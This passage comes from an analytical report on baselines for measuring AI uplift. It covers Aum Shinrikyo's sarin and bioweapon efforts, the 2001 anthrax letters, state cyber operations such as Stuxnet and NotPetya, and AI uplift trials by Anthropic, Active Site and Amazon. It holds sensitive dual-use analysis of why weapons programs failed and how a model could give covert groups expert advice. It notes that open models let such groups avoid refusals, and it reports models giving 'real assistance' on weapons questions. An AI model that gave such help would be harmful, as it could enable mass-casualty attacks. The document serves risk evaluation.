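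Danzig and colleagues calculate from members' recollections that the sect made about 450 metric tons of liquid in 1990. Bleek doubts that the recollections are accurate, since this much liquid would fill dozens of large trucks. Even if the figure is right, the liquid was harmless, so comparing programs by tonnage would overstate Aum's capability in 1990 by ranking it alongside a government's.

### Sarin at Matsumoto and Tokyo

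The chemical work went better. Tsuchiya made his first 10 to 20 grams of sarin in the summer of 1993, and Murai then ordered 70 tons, at least 3.5 million times as much. About a hundred members built and ran a plant to produce it. The first edition of Danzig's study reported that the plant made a small amount of sarin. The second edition withdrew this claim because further interviews indicated that the plant never made any finished sarin and that all the sarin the sect used came from a laboratory.

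Late in 1993 the sect twice tried and failed to kill the leader of a rival religious movement with sarin. On June 27, 1994, members released the gas near the homes of judges in Matsumoto who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. The judges survived, but the wind carried the gas to neighboring buildings, where it killed eight people and injured about 200. Police suspected one of the victims because he had weedkiller at home.

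At least one of the sect's smaller attacks with other chemicals succeeded. In December 1994, members killed a 28-year-old office worker with VX, another nerve agent, because they took him for a police informer. Danzig and colleagues include the killing in their chronology but describe these smaller attacks as consistently unsuccessful, and Bleek repeats this.

On January 1, 1995, a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the sect's compound. The leaders panicked and had their stocks destroyed. In March they learned that police were planning a raid, and Tsuchiya made a new batch within two days. It was about 35 percent pure, compared with 70 percent for the sarin used at Matsumoto. On March 20 five members released the sarin on subway trains that passed near police headquarters.

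The death toll in Tokyo rose from 11 in the prosecutors' first count to 13 in later ones. Counts of the injured vary much more. Prosecutors first counted 3,796, and a later official figure was 6,252. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives more than 5,500, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives 1,039, which probably covers only people who needed hospital care. Danzig and colleagues explain that the highest figure consists mainly of people who applied for compensation, and that probably only a few hundred suffered severe physical injuries. Some survivors still had memory problems seven years later.

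These differences matter for the legal definition of a catastrophe. The California and New York laws set the threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a few hundred people were seriously hurt in Tokyo, that attack was well over the threshold. Neither it nor the Matsumoto attack would qualify if only deaths counted, since the two together killed 21 people.

### Loyalty, secrecy and haste

About a dozen leaders did nearly all the important work, from the research to the attacks. A government can advertise for a bacteriologist, but Aum had to choose the closest match among the people it trusted, so it gave a program based on bacteria to Endo, who had studied viruses. Endo owed his rank mostly to his religious standing and fundraising success, and that rank kept his program going through years of failure. Tsuchiya, a much better scientist, was officially his subordinate.

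Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse. The leaders avoided ordinary suppliers who might remember them, and preferred to build equipment themselves even when they could have bought something better. What they built kept breaking down, and they could not ask an outside specialist what was going wrong. Endo blamed the sprayers, others blamed the bacteria, and nobody in the sect knew enough to tell who was right.

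They also started large-scale production without establishing that what they were making was dangerous. Nakagawa tested the 1990 liquid on mice and found no clear effect, although some died, which left him unsure. A member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned but showed no signs of poisoning. In 1993 several leaders accidentally inhaled the supposed anthrax and stayed healthy. The group continued its releases despite these results.

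Much of the haste came from Asahara, who changed his mind often and wanted results at once. Workers at the chemical plant rushed the welding, pipes leaked, and an accident in July 1994 brought complaints from the neighbors. When the sect was preparing its first truck for a sarin attack, a builder warned Murai that the truck would catch fire, but Murai told him to carry on. It caught fire during the attack, and the driver survived severe poisoning only because he got an antidote.

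In the Soviet program, too, secrecy kept specialists apart and scientists had reason to hide failure. But the Soviet government could keep going through decades of mistakes, and its weapons scientists did not have to fear the police. Aum dismantled its work in 1990 and again in early 1995 because it expected a raid. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure did not deter the sect but badly disrupted it, even though the police were slow to act and Japan had no law against making poison gas.

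Danzig and colleagues attribute the chemists' success and Endo's failure partly to Tsuchiya's talent, but more to the difference between chemistry and biology. Biological work depends more on tacit knowledge, and it is harder to tell whether a batch is any good. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. This explanation is plausible and fits the Soviet experience, but Aum's case alone can't confirm it, because the sect put its best scientist on the easier problem.

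### Out of reach, or only a few years away

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), senior American politicians and scholars predicted that an attack with mass casualties would follow within five or ten years, but none came. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001), Rosenau had already argued that the sect's failure showed mass-casualty bioterrorism to be much harder than people often claimed. Asahara seems to have come to a similar view. Bleek reports that he suspected the Americans of exaggerating the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

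Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, makes the broadest version of this argument in the September 2026 issue of the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, *CTC Sentinel*, concluding that terrorists could not deploy true weapons of mass destruction because the barriers were so high. Aum had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and its attack in a crowded, enclosed subway killed 13 people. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers said the blast killed the victims, not the gas. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but it produced only weak mustard gas. Several militants planned to use the poison ricin but never did.

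Bergen does not expect this to last. He thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens in ways that earlier groups could not. He points to warnings from the heads of AI companies and to 16 new viruses, none of them a danger to people, that Stanford scientists designed with AI and made in 2026. He also cites Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that asked 27 AI models about such weapons and judged that a third gave "real assistance". His evidence about the past is much stronger than his evidence about the future, because it comes from groups that tried to build weapons. Experts made the Stanford viruses in a laboratory, and the test of 27 models doesn't show whether anyone could have acted on the answers. He acknowledges that making new viruses is still highly complex and needs special facilities.

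Few terrorist groups have succeeded with chemical or biological weapons, but that may be partly because few have tried. Bergen observes that terrorists usually stick to simple methods. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, nearly four times as many as the sarin killed in Tokyo. If guns and trucks are that effective, most groups have little reason to attempt a chemical or biological weapon, and those that do try could succeed more often than the record suggests. A model that made such weapons easier to develop could also make more groups want them.

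The opposite reading is that Aum came close. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, wrote that non-state groups could make chemical and biological agents, which is true of sarin, since Aum made it. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette. They argue that the Tokyo attack would have killed more people if Aum's leaders had not destroyed their purer sarin a few months earlier, or if they had released the sarin they had more effectively. Nakagawa told them the sect would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

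There is some reason to doubt Nakagawa's forecast. He also said that Murai and the plant's designer did not know how to manage a large project. Only one member of the sect had experience running a chemical plant, and that was one year at a different kind of plant. More time would have helped only if the sect had used it to learn, which it sometimes did. The truck at Matsumoto was much better than the one that caught fire six months earlier, and the sect changed its approach after each biological failure. "A few more years" is believable for the chemical program, but nothing in the record suggests that the biological program was close to success.

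### Which failures advice could have repaired

A capable AI model might have made it easier for the sect to get expert advice while keeping its work secret, as it might for a covert state program. Endo could not consult a bacteriologist without risking exposure, but he and any colleagues who doubted him could have consulted a model. The company behind a closed model might have noticed or refused such requests, but the sect could have avoided that by using an open one.

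Advice might also have helped the sect plan. Somebody with industrial experience would have told Murai that going from a few grams to 70 tons in one step was absurd. A competent biologist would have insisted on knowing whether the product worked before making tons of it.

The leaders ignored good advice they already had. Murai had been warned about the truck. After one of the anthrax releases in 1993 failed, Nakagawa correctly told Asahara that he thought the strain was bad. A man had also climbed out of the tank unharmed, which was strong evidence that its contents were not toxic. Because members took Asahara's orders as the will of God, the sect might have ignored a correct answer from an AI system as it ignored one from a doctor. It might instead have given the system's answer more weight than a junior member's, particularly if Asahara had asked the question himself, and the record is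 not enough to tell which would have happened.

Other failures had little to do with information. Advice would not have given Endo the hands-on skill he lacked, at least not quickly, and trials with novices are needed to measure how far a model can make up for that. Advice also would not have repaired bad welds, kept the police away, or stopped Asahara from demanding quick results.

Bleek adds that fixing one fault in the biological program would only have exposed the next. If Endo had obtained a dangerous strain, he would probably have struggled to grow it. If he had succeeded, members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their crude methods would have made few other people ill.

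A model that gives decent help with every step of a weapons project could add more danger than a specialist who solves one step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has four steps and a 20 percent chance of getting through each. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. An expert who raises one step to 90 percent brings the total to only 0.72 percent, while a general adviser who raises every step to 60 percent brings it to about 13 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent. In Aum they were not, because the same leaders made bad decisions at every step, so advice that didn't change those decisions would have achieved less than the arithmetic implies.

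The baseline also differs between the chemical and biological programs. In 1993, a group like Aum could already make enough sarin in a laboratory to kill people, so a model that helped with this would add little except speed. A model could have added far more to the sarin plant, which never worked, and the most to the biological program. But the biological program also needed the most help of a kind that words may not supply.

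### The anthrax letters of 2001

Bleek knows of only one other non-state effort to make and spread an airborne biological weapon. In autumn 2001, somebody mailed seven letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher with access to the US government's secure laboratories, was solely responsible.

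If the FBI was right, Ivins, a trained scientist working alone, killed five people with a few letters, while Aum's entire biological program killed no one. He would have had nearly everything that Endo lacked: years of practice with the right organism, a proper laboratory and a dangerous strain. A government would have provided all of this, although no government ordered the attack. He would therefore fit neither the category of state programs nor that of groups acting without a state's resources. An evaluator who classifies the letters as "non-state" will overestimate what people can do without those resources.

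But the attribution is disputed. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the FBI's laboratory work and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI had also relied on other kinds of evidence.

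The choice of baseline depends more on whether the sender had state training than on whether Ivins was guilty. If another government scientist sent the letters, the lesson about access and skill would be the same. But if the sender had learned to do this without any such background, the letters, which killed five people, would be the best evidence that a lone outsider can make a deadly biological weapon, and that one could do so two decades before capable AI models.

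Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Aum's dozens of releases all used material from the same failing program, so they count as roughly one attempt. At 95 percent confidence, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95 percent. Ten independent failures would rule out rates above 26 percent, but there are not ten comparable programs to count. The cases do show that a rich sect with one good chemist could make a nerve agent and kill people with it, and that the same sect, despite its money, failed to produce a working biological weapon in five years. Neither result shows the limit of what a better-run group could do, since Aum's own members described it as very badly run.

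## Stuxnet, WannaCry and NotPetya: state cyber operations and their spread

Governments break into computer networks to steal information and sometimes to cause damage. Like a biological weapons program, a state hacking program needs specialists, money and secrecy, but it produces code, which anyone who obtains it can easily copy. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, is still the usual example of what a state can do with long preparation. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, reused a leaked American tool and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

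### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Neither government has acknowledged the operation or published its budget or team size. The program began under the Bush administration, before January 2009, and continued under the Obama administration. The main visible damage came in the winter of 2009–10, so the work took at least most of a year, and probably several years.

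Max Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, describes the preparation for Stuxnet in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. The attackers mapped the plant, rebuilt part of it with centrifuges from Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, and repeatedly tested their code there. They needed nuclear scientists and spies as well as programmers. Smeets (2022) writes in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that a Dutch agent posing as a mechanic helped collect intelligence about the centrifuges.

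Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and security at Cornell University, compared Stuxnet's costs to the attackers and to Iran. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Slayton (2017) used the comparison to dispute the common belief that attackers in cyberspace have the advantage. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, Slayton (2017) says the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, but stresses that these are order-of-magnitude estimates. Most of the money went on skilled people and intelligence. Aum Shinrikyo might have been able to afford such an attack, but it could hardly have placed an agent at Natanz or obtained the right centrifuges to practice on.

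In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (2010), the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that tracks nuclear programs, links Stuxnet to Iran's removal of about 1,000 centrifuges. The Cato Institute puts the loss at up to 10 percent of Iran's enrichment capacity. The report says these centrifuges were unreliable and that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year. If both figures are right, Stuxnet destroyed about as many machines in a few months as the plant might have lost to ordinary breakdowns in a year. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the same period.

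Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran vary widely. Slayton's policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, gives less than three months, while Lewis (2020) reports an estimate of a year and a half to two years. The length of the delay depends largely on what Iran would have done without the attack. Uranium production figures alone show little delay. A long estimate is plausible only if production would otherwise have grown much faster, or if the search for the fault held up later expansion. Smeets says that some Iranian scientists lost their jobs because their superiors blamed them for the breakdowns, a harm that production figures would not capture. Still, the rise in production makes the short estimate easier to defend.

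Slayton lists Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) among the works that use Stuxnet to show how difficult such attacks are, and a 2013 article by Lucas Kello among those that use it to show how easy they are. She sides with Lindsay. Breaking into a network can be cheap, but sabotaging a machine requires knowing how engineers run it, and much of that is tacit knowledge that they never write down. A lack of tacit knowledge also slowed the Soviet biological weapons program. At Natanz, however, the victim had the knowledge, and the attackers had to send people to get it.

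Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's article, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton answered that it deserves study because many states want to cause physical damage through computers, and pointed out that Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016. Valeriano's objection matters if Stuxnet is supposed to represent a typical state operation, but less for the ceiling test, because Stuxnet is good evidence of what the most capable states could do in about 2010.

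### The leak and the attacks of 2017

In April 2017 an anonymous group published a collection of hacking tools that experts attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, worked on Windows computers worldwide. North Korean state hackers used it in WannaCry in May, and Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya in June.

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It disrupted organizations worldwide, including Britain's National Health Service, but it earned the hackers very little, partly because they had built it badly. Cyence, a firm that models losses from cyberattacks, estimated the damage at $4 billion. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) uses that estimate in a review of 24 costly cyber incidents since 1998.

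NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files, so it simply destroyed data. It started with the users of a Ukrainian tax program and reached at least 65 countries, according to CyOTE (2025), a US program on the security of industrial systems. It even damaged Russian organizations. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed Russia, and the White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate (Insurance Journal, 2018).

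Some of the largest known losses were outside Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The Council on Foreign Relations' review of the year lists $300 million for FedEx, about $150 million for the food company Mondelez and $68 million for Nuance, which transcribes medical records. The drug company Merck reported $300 million for one quarter and expected to lose about as much in the next. Its production stopped, and it had to borrow vaccines from a US government stockpile. Including Merck's expected loss, the five companies' losses total about $1.4 billion.

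The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. Johansmeyer traces it to the White House and says it became standard partly through the popular press, including an article in *Wired*. He accepts it mainly because he considers the source credible. He excludes estimates of $3 billion and $57 billion from the research organization RAND as outliers, which leaves three between $8 billion and $10 billion. But the $8 billion estimate comes from an offhand remark he made himself at an insurance workshop, so the agreement among the three is weak evidence. NotPetya probably cost at least a few billion dollars, and the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

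The share of the damage that occurred outside Ukraine, the intended target, is also unclear. CyOTE puts 75 percent of reported infections in Ukraine, and Axios, citing the security company ESET, puts 80 percent of the damage there. Eighty percent of $10 billion would be $8 billion, or about 7 percent of Ukraine's GDP that year, which seems too high. Either the $10 billion total is exaggerated, or ESET's figure is a share of infected computers and more than 20 percent of the financial loss fell on other countries.

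States have not clearly done the most financial damage. By Johansmeyer's estimates, nine of the other incidents cost more than NotPetya after inflation, all of them between 2000 and 2008. One was ILOVEYOU, a self-spreading program written by a computing student in the Philippines. Even the lowest estimate of its cost exceeds the standard figure for NotPetya in today's money. The ranking is shaky because several of the nine estimates come from mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading alarm. Even so, an evaluator would have trouble defending the assumption that only states could cause billions of dollars of damage before AI.

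### What spreads and what does not

Soviet weapons institutes had great difficulty taking over one another's work, even though they belonged to the same program. By contrast, two foreign governments were using the NSA's tool within three months of its publication, without having to repeat the research behind it. Anyone else with an internet connection could have obtained it. In an interview with Hear This Idea, Smeets agreed that the 2017 attacks would probably have spread much less without the leak.

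Others who obtained the tool did not gain its builders' skill. WannaCry's creators had a tool from one of the world's best hacking agencies but collected little ransom. Such a tool gets an attacker into a computer, but the attacker still has to avoid detection, extend the access and know how to use it.

Smeets's book *No Shortcuts* (2022) explains why even governments find cyber operations hard. More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but few of them conduct operations. Nakayama's review of the book (2023) names China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the United States among those that do. Smeets says a state needs people, exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws), other tools, infrastructure and organization. He considers people the most important. An effective command needs linguists, lawyers, strategists, administrators and analysts who know the target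 country, as well as hackers.

Smeets thinks exploits may matter least, though they get the most public attention. Most military operations use flaws that the software's maker already knows about. Rob Joyce, who led the NSA's hacking unit, said that an attacker with patience and focus will get into any large network without using secret flaws. Practice is harder to arrange. The US Army is investing about a billion dollars in a simulated network for training, while many European ones cost a few million. Some commands are allowed to operate only in wartime, so their staff get little experience and tend to leave for other jobs.

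Smeets argues that cyberattacks differ greatly in difficulty depending on how precise they must be. This is his answer to the objection that WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a powerful exploit. He compares cyberattacks with stealing a handbag from a car. A thief who will accept any handbag can smash a window on a dark street, but one who must take a particular bag from a particular moving car at two in the afternoon needs information, a plan and probably some help. Smeets says that one hacking course is enough for the untargeted kind of cyberattack. Leaked tools therefore help much more with attacks like NotPetya, where the attackers don't much care who else gets hurt, than with an operation like Stuxnet.

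Some criminal groups are also patient and organized. Smeets also studied Conti, a ransomware group with salaried staff and a personnel department, and says that such groups have resources many state units lack. A non-state actor in cyberspace can therefore be anything from a student to an organization better equipped than some governments' cyber commands.

Skill with living material, which people learn in a laboratory, is most of what fails to spread in biology. In hacking, it is mostly the labor of studying a target, planning and persisting through failures, much of which people do at a computer. A capable AI model could do some of this labor, and states and criminals have already used models in real intrusions. Anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of a model, so the labor could become almost as easy to copy as the tools. In a modest example, which is Smeets's main worry,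 criminals who steal huge quantities of documents can now use AI to find out what is in them, even in a language they don't speak. But a model would have been less help with unwritten knowledge that only engineers at a plant like Natanz have.

### A baseline that moves without AI

Within weeks, the 2017 leak increased what many attackers could do, without any AI model. An evaluator who measures a model against an out-of-date baseline will attribute changes like this to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's chance of carrying out a major attack is 5 percent in January. A leak raises it to 15 percent by July, and a model released that month raises it to 20 percent. An evaluator using the January baseline would attribute an increase of 15 percentage points to the model, although the leak caused 10 of them.

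The baseline can also fall, because software makers repair flaws and computer owners eventually install the repairs. Johansmeyer cites an earlier article in which Smeets calls cyberweapons short-lived and contrasts them with Kalashnikov rifles from the 1950s that still work. If the group's chance without AI drops to 8 percent two years later and its chance with the model stays at 20 percent, the model then adds 12 percentage points, but an evaluator still using the July baseline would count only 5.

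A baseline built only from past attacks will underestimate what states can do, because governments often do less than they could. After Stuxnet, the United States prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable infrastructure across Iran if nuclear negotiations failed, but never carried it out. Smeets said on the podcast Hear This Idea that he had no doubt an unrestrained actor with American capabilities could cause havoc.

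But restraint does not explain everything. Russia had little reason to hold back after invading Ukraine in 2022, yet its attempt to shut down part of the country's power grid with a cyberattack failed. Plans like Nitro Zeus might fail too. Nobody outside the governments involved can say how likely that is, and insiders disagree about how effective their operations have been.

NotPetya, the most damaging state operation, was partly out of control. Smeets thinks the Russian hackers must have known that it would spread beyond Ukraine, but he doubts that they expected the consequences. The $10 billion in damage is therefore a poor measure both of what Russia chose to do and of what it could do if it tried to cause as much damage as possible. Even Stuxnet, which its creators designed for one plant, infected computers around the world, including in the United States. It did not sabotage them, but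 their owners had to pay to remove it. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) lists the common claim that a programming error let Stuxnet escape among the misconceptions about the operation.

These problems make it difficult to set a baseline for a risk calculation. An evaluator can describe in some detail what states have done, but has little basis for saying how often they would succeed. Slayton doubts that anyone can usefully predict a cyber operation's chance of success, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and each target is different. Valeriano suggested using data from military exercises. Slayton had already asked an organizer of an NSA exercise in 2015 how many attempts a successful intrusion takes. The organizers did not record this, and they considered the exercise too artificial to be a good source.

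### Attackers in the Frontier Model Forum's report

AI companies use past attacks to decide what to guard against. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises them to start with the worst plausible outcomes, and cites NotPetya and the Morris Worm as precedents for catastrophic attacks. It then advises them to write a scenario that specifies the attacker, the steps of the attack and the likely damage, and to identify the steps where a model's help would matter most.

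Both precedents are attacks that got out of control. A graduate student released the Morris Worm in 1988, and it spread much faster than he had intended. Johansmeyer considers its economic effect too small to matter. The two cases come from opposite ends of the range of attackers, and they help us imagine how bad an accident could be. Stuxnet would be a better precedent than either for a state deliberately using its full capability against a well-defended target.

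The Frontier Model Forum ranks attackers by skill, from novices to "advanced persistent threat groups", the industry's term for highly skilled, well-resourced hackers, who often work for governments. Company thresholds mostly concern the lower end. The Forum finds a consensus on two dangers: a model that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. The threshold for non-experts is close to the ceiling test, because it concerns people gaining abilities they lacked. The threshold for autonomous attacks does not depend on the user's skill. OpenAI's cyber thresholds, for example, describe what the model can do without specifying who uses it.

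Few companies apply anything like the recipient test. The Forum acknowledges that company frameworks generally do not discuss highly skilled groups, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its highest threshold covers a model that enables a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against well-protected targets. The Forum suggests two possible reasons for the omission, which are that highly skilled groups may gain less from AI at first and may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible, at least while the models are less skilled than the experts. The second is weak, because Russia's military released NotPetya, one of the Forum's two precedents, and North Korea's hackers disrupted British hospitals.

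The wording of a threshold can also cause the baseline to move. Amazon's threshold covers "material uplift" beyond what publicly available research and tools provide. Once somebody leaks a state's hacking tools, those tools become part of the baseline. The same model would then appear to add less, even though the leak had increased the total danger.

The Forum leaves open whether companies should worry more about many novices who each gain a little or about one actor who gains the ability to carry out a very large attack. A model that helps thousands of people commit small frauds might overwhelm defenders without enabling anything as large as NotPetya. A test that measures how much one user improves would not detect this risk.

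## Trials of how much AI helps people without expertise

In an uplift trial, researchers usually assign people without expertise at random to one of two groups and give both groups the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Experts grade the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them. Because the groups were assigned at random, a difference in scores too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

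The control group, which works without the model, serves as the baseline. Its members show what a novice can do with search engines, textbooks and videos, so they represent the least capable non-state attackers. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative. But non-state attackers also include groups with money and scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo had, and a control group of novices cannot represent them.

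Companies test novices because their policies are mostly about novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of six member companies and found that they used slightly different versions of one biological threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. This is close to the ceiling test, with a novice as the user. The companies fully agreed only on the importance of low-skilled users. They had not settled how much help is "significant" or which year's resources to use for the comparison. The Forum recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or safeguards, because information alone does not give anyone a laboratory or dangerous materials.

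### Anthropic's planning trial

Trials by RAND and OpenAI in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic found a much larger benefit in 2025 with Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through two contractors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, an AI safety nonprofit, looked for such trials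 at seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

The control group scored 25 percent, the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent (1.70 times the control score), and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent (2.53 times the control score). All the participants' plans had critical failures. One mistake can make a plan fail even if it earns most of the marks, so a score of 63 percent did not mean a workable plan or a 63 percent chance of success.

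Anthropic's stated limit was 2.8 times the control score. The control group scored 25 percent, so the Opus 4 group would have had to score 70 percent to reach it. Some outside commentary gives the limit as 5 times, but that cannot be the limit for this score because it would require 125 percent. It could describe something else, such as an increase in the estimated risk. Using 5 by mistake makes the Opus 4 group's result of 2.53 times look like about half the limit, when it was 90 percent of it.

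The trial was also too small to show reliably whether the model was over or under the limit. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63 percent plus or minus 13 points. Even if the control score were exactly right, the ratio could be from 2.0 to 3.0. The control score was just as uncertain. In a group of ten, one person who scores 50 percent instead of zero raises the average by five points. If the control group had averaged 20 percent, the ratio would have been 3.15, which is over the limit.

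Anthropic applied stronger safeguards even though the result, 2.53, was below the limit of 2.8. *Claude 4*, a summary of the company's report on the model, quotes Anthropic as calling the result "sufficiently close" to the limit. Together with other tests, this left the company unable to rule out the need for the safeguards. That was a sensible reading of such a small trial, but a company with commercial reasons to avoid the safeguards could have argued that the result was under the limit.

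### Novices in a laboratory

Planning how to make something is much easier than making it. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a stand-in virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The 77 people in the AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet, but all known AI tools were blocked, including search engines' AI summaries.

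The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis of all five tasks added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success.

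The main result is much less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. With the lower numbers, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with a success rate of about 17 percent for people with AI, more than ten points above the internet group's.

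The trial also tests part of the argument that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people can learn some hands-on skills by watching videos. The results show that the internet had already made it possible for novices to learn some tacit knowledge without a colleague to teach them in person. They don't show that tacit knowledge is unimportant, because almost no one completed the later tasks.

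AI helped novices much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a scientific background on written questions and 47 people with scientific backgrounds on programming tasks. Gupta and colleagues report that AI made these novices 4.16 times as accurate. Active Site's participants used some of the same models, so the much smaller effect in the laboratory probably has more to do with the work than with the models. The two ratios measure different things, so dividing one by the other would not give the share of knowledge that remains useful in the laboratory.

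### Amazon's trial across four kinds of weapon

Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a much larger planning trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. It had 527 participants and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned an attack with only the internet, and another used an unreleased model. A third group planned with the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The trial could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

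Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" before they looked at the results, which many company policies fail to do. A gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale, such as ten percentage points on an estimated chance of success. It also had to appear in both new and revised plans. Only the model's help with radiological weapons met this standard. The model brought no material uplift for biological weapons, which most other trials have focused on. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 69 percent of the chemical cases, but the chemical plans did not improve enough to meet the standard. Amazon changed the model before releasing it more widely, and in a repeat of the test, it no longer crossed the thresholds.

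A positive finding required both material uplift and sufficiently reliable plans. The researchers judged reliability by comparing the plans with past plots. They found 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently intended a release, and 23 of those (26 percent) resulted in one. The trial's experts gave the biological plans a 7 percent chance of getting that far, which was below the historical rate. The radiological plans had an estimated chance of 23 percent, which was above the historical rate of 3 in 42 (7 percent).

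This makes the test hardest to fail for the weapons with which past attackers were most successful. The required chance of success was 55 percent for chemical weapons, so a plan with a 23 percent chance would be "reliable" in the radiological test and unreliable in the chemical one. A historical success rate is useful for checking whether a forecast is realistic but is a strange measure of how much danger is acceptable. This stage also has no control group, so a novice using only the internet might exceed the radiological figure too.

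The experts' estimates are another weak point. They gave the chemical plans an 11 percent chance of delivering a weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, as if every weapon delivered would cause at least a hundred casualties. In the historical records the researchers used, only 11 of the 214 chemical plots that led to actual use caused that many. The trial's scenarios aimed for mass casualties, which explains some of the difference, but the experts were probably too confident that a release would cause them.

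### From a trial result to expected deaths

Gupta and colleagues use scores to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Righetti's estimate of epidemic risk goes further by converting a hypothetical trial result into expected deaths. In that hypothetical trial, AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months.

The calculation starts with the number of people who have enough money for the equipment, divided by education. It multiplies each group by the share who could make a virus, the share who could overcome practical obstacles such as the police, and the share who would try in a given year. These are the main estimates:

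| Education | People worldwide | Could make a virus, without → with AI | Would try each year, per million able to, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
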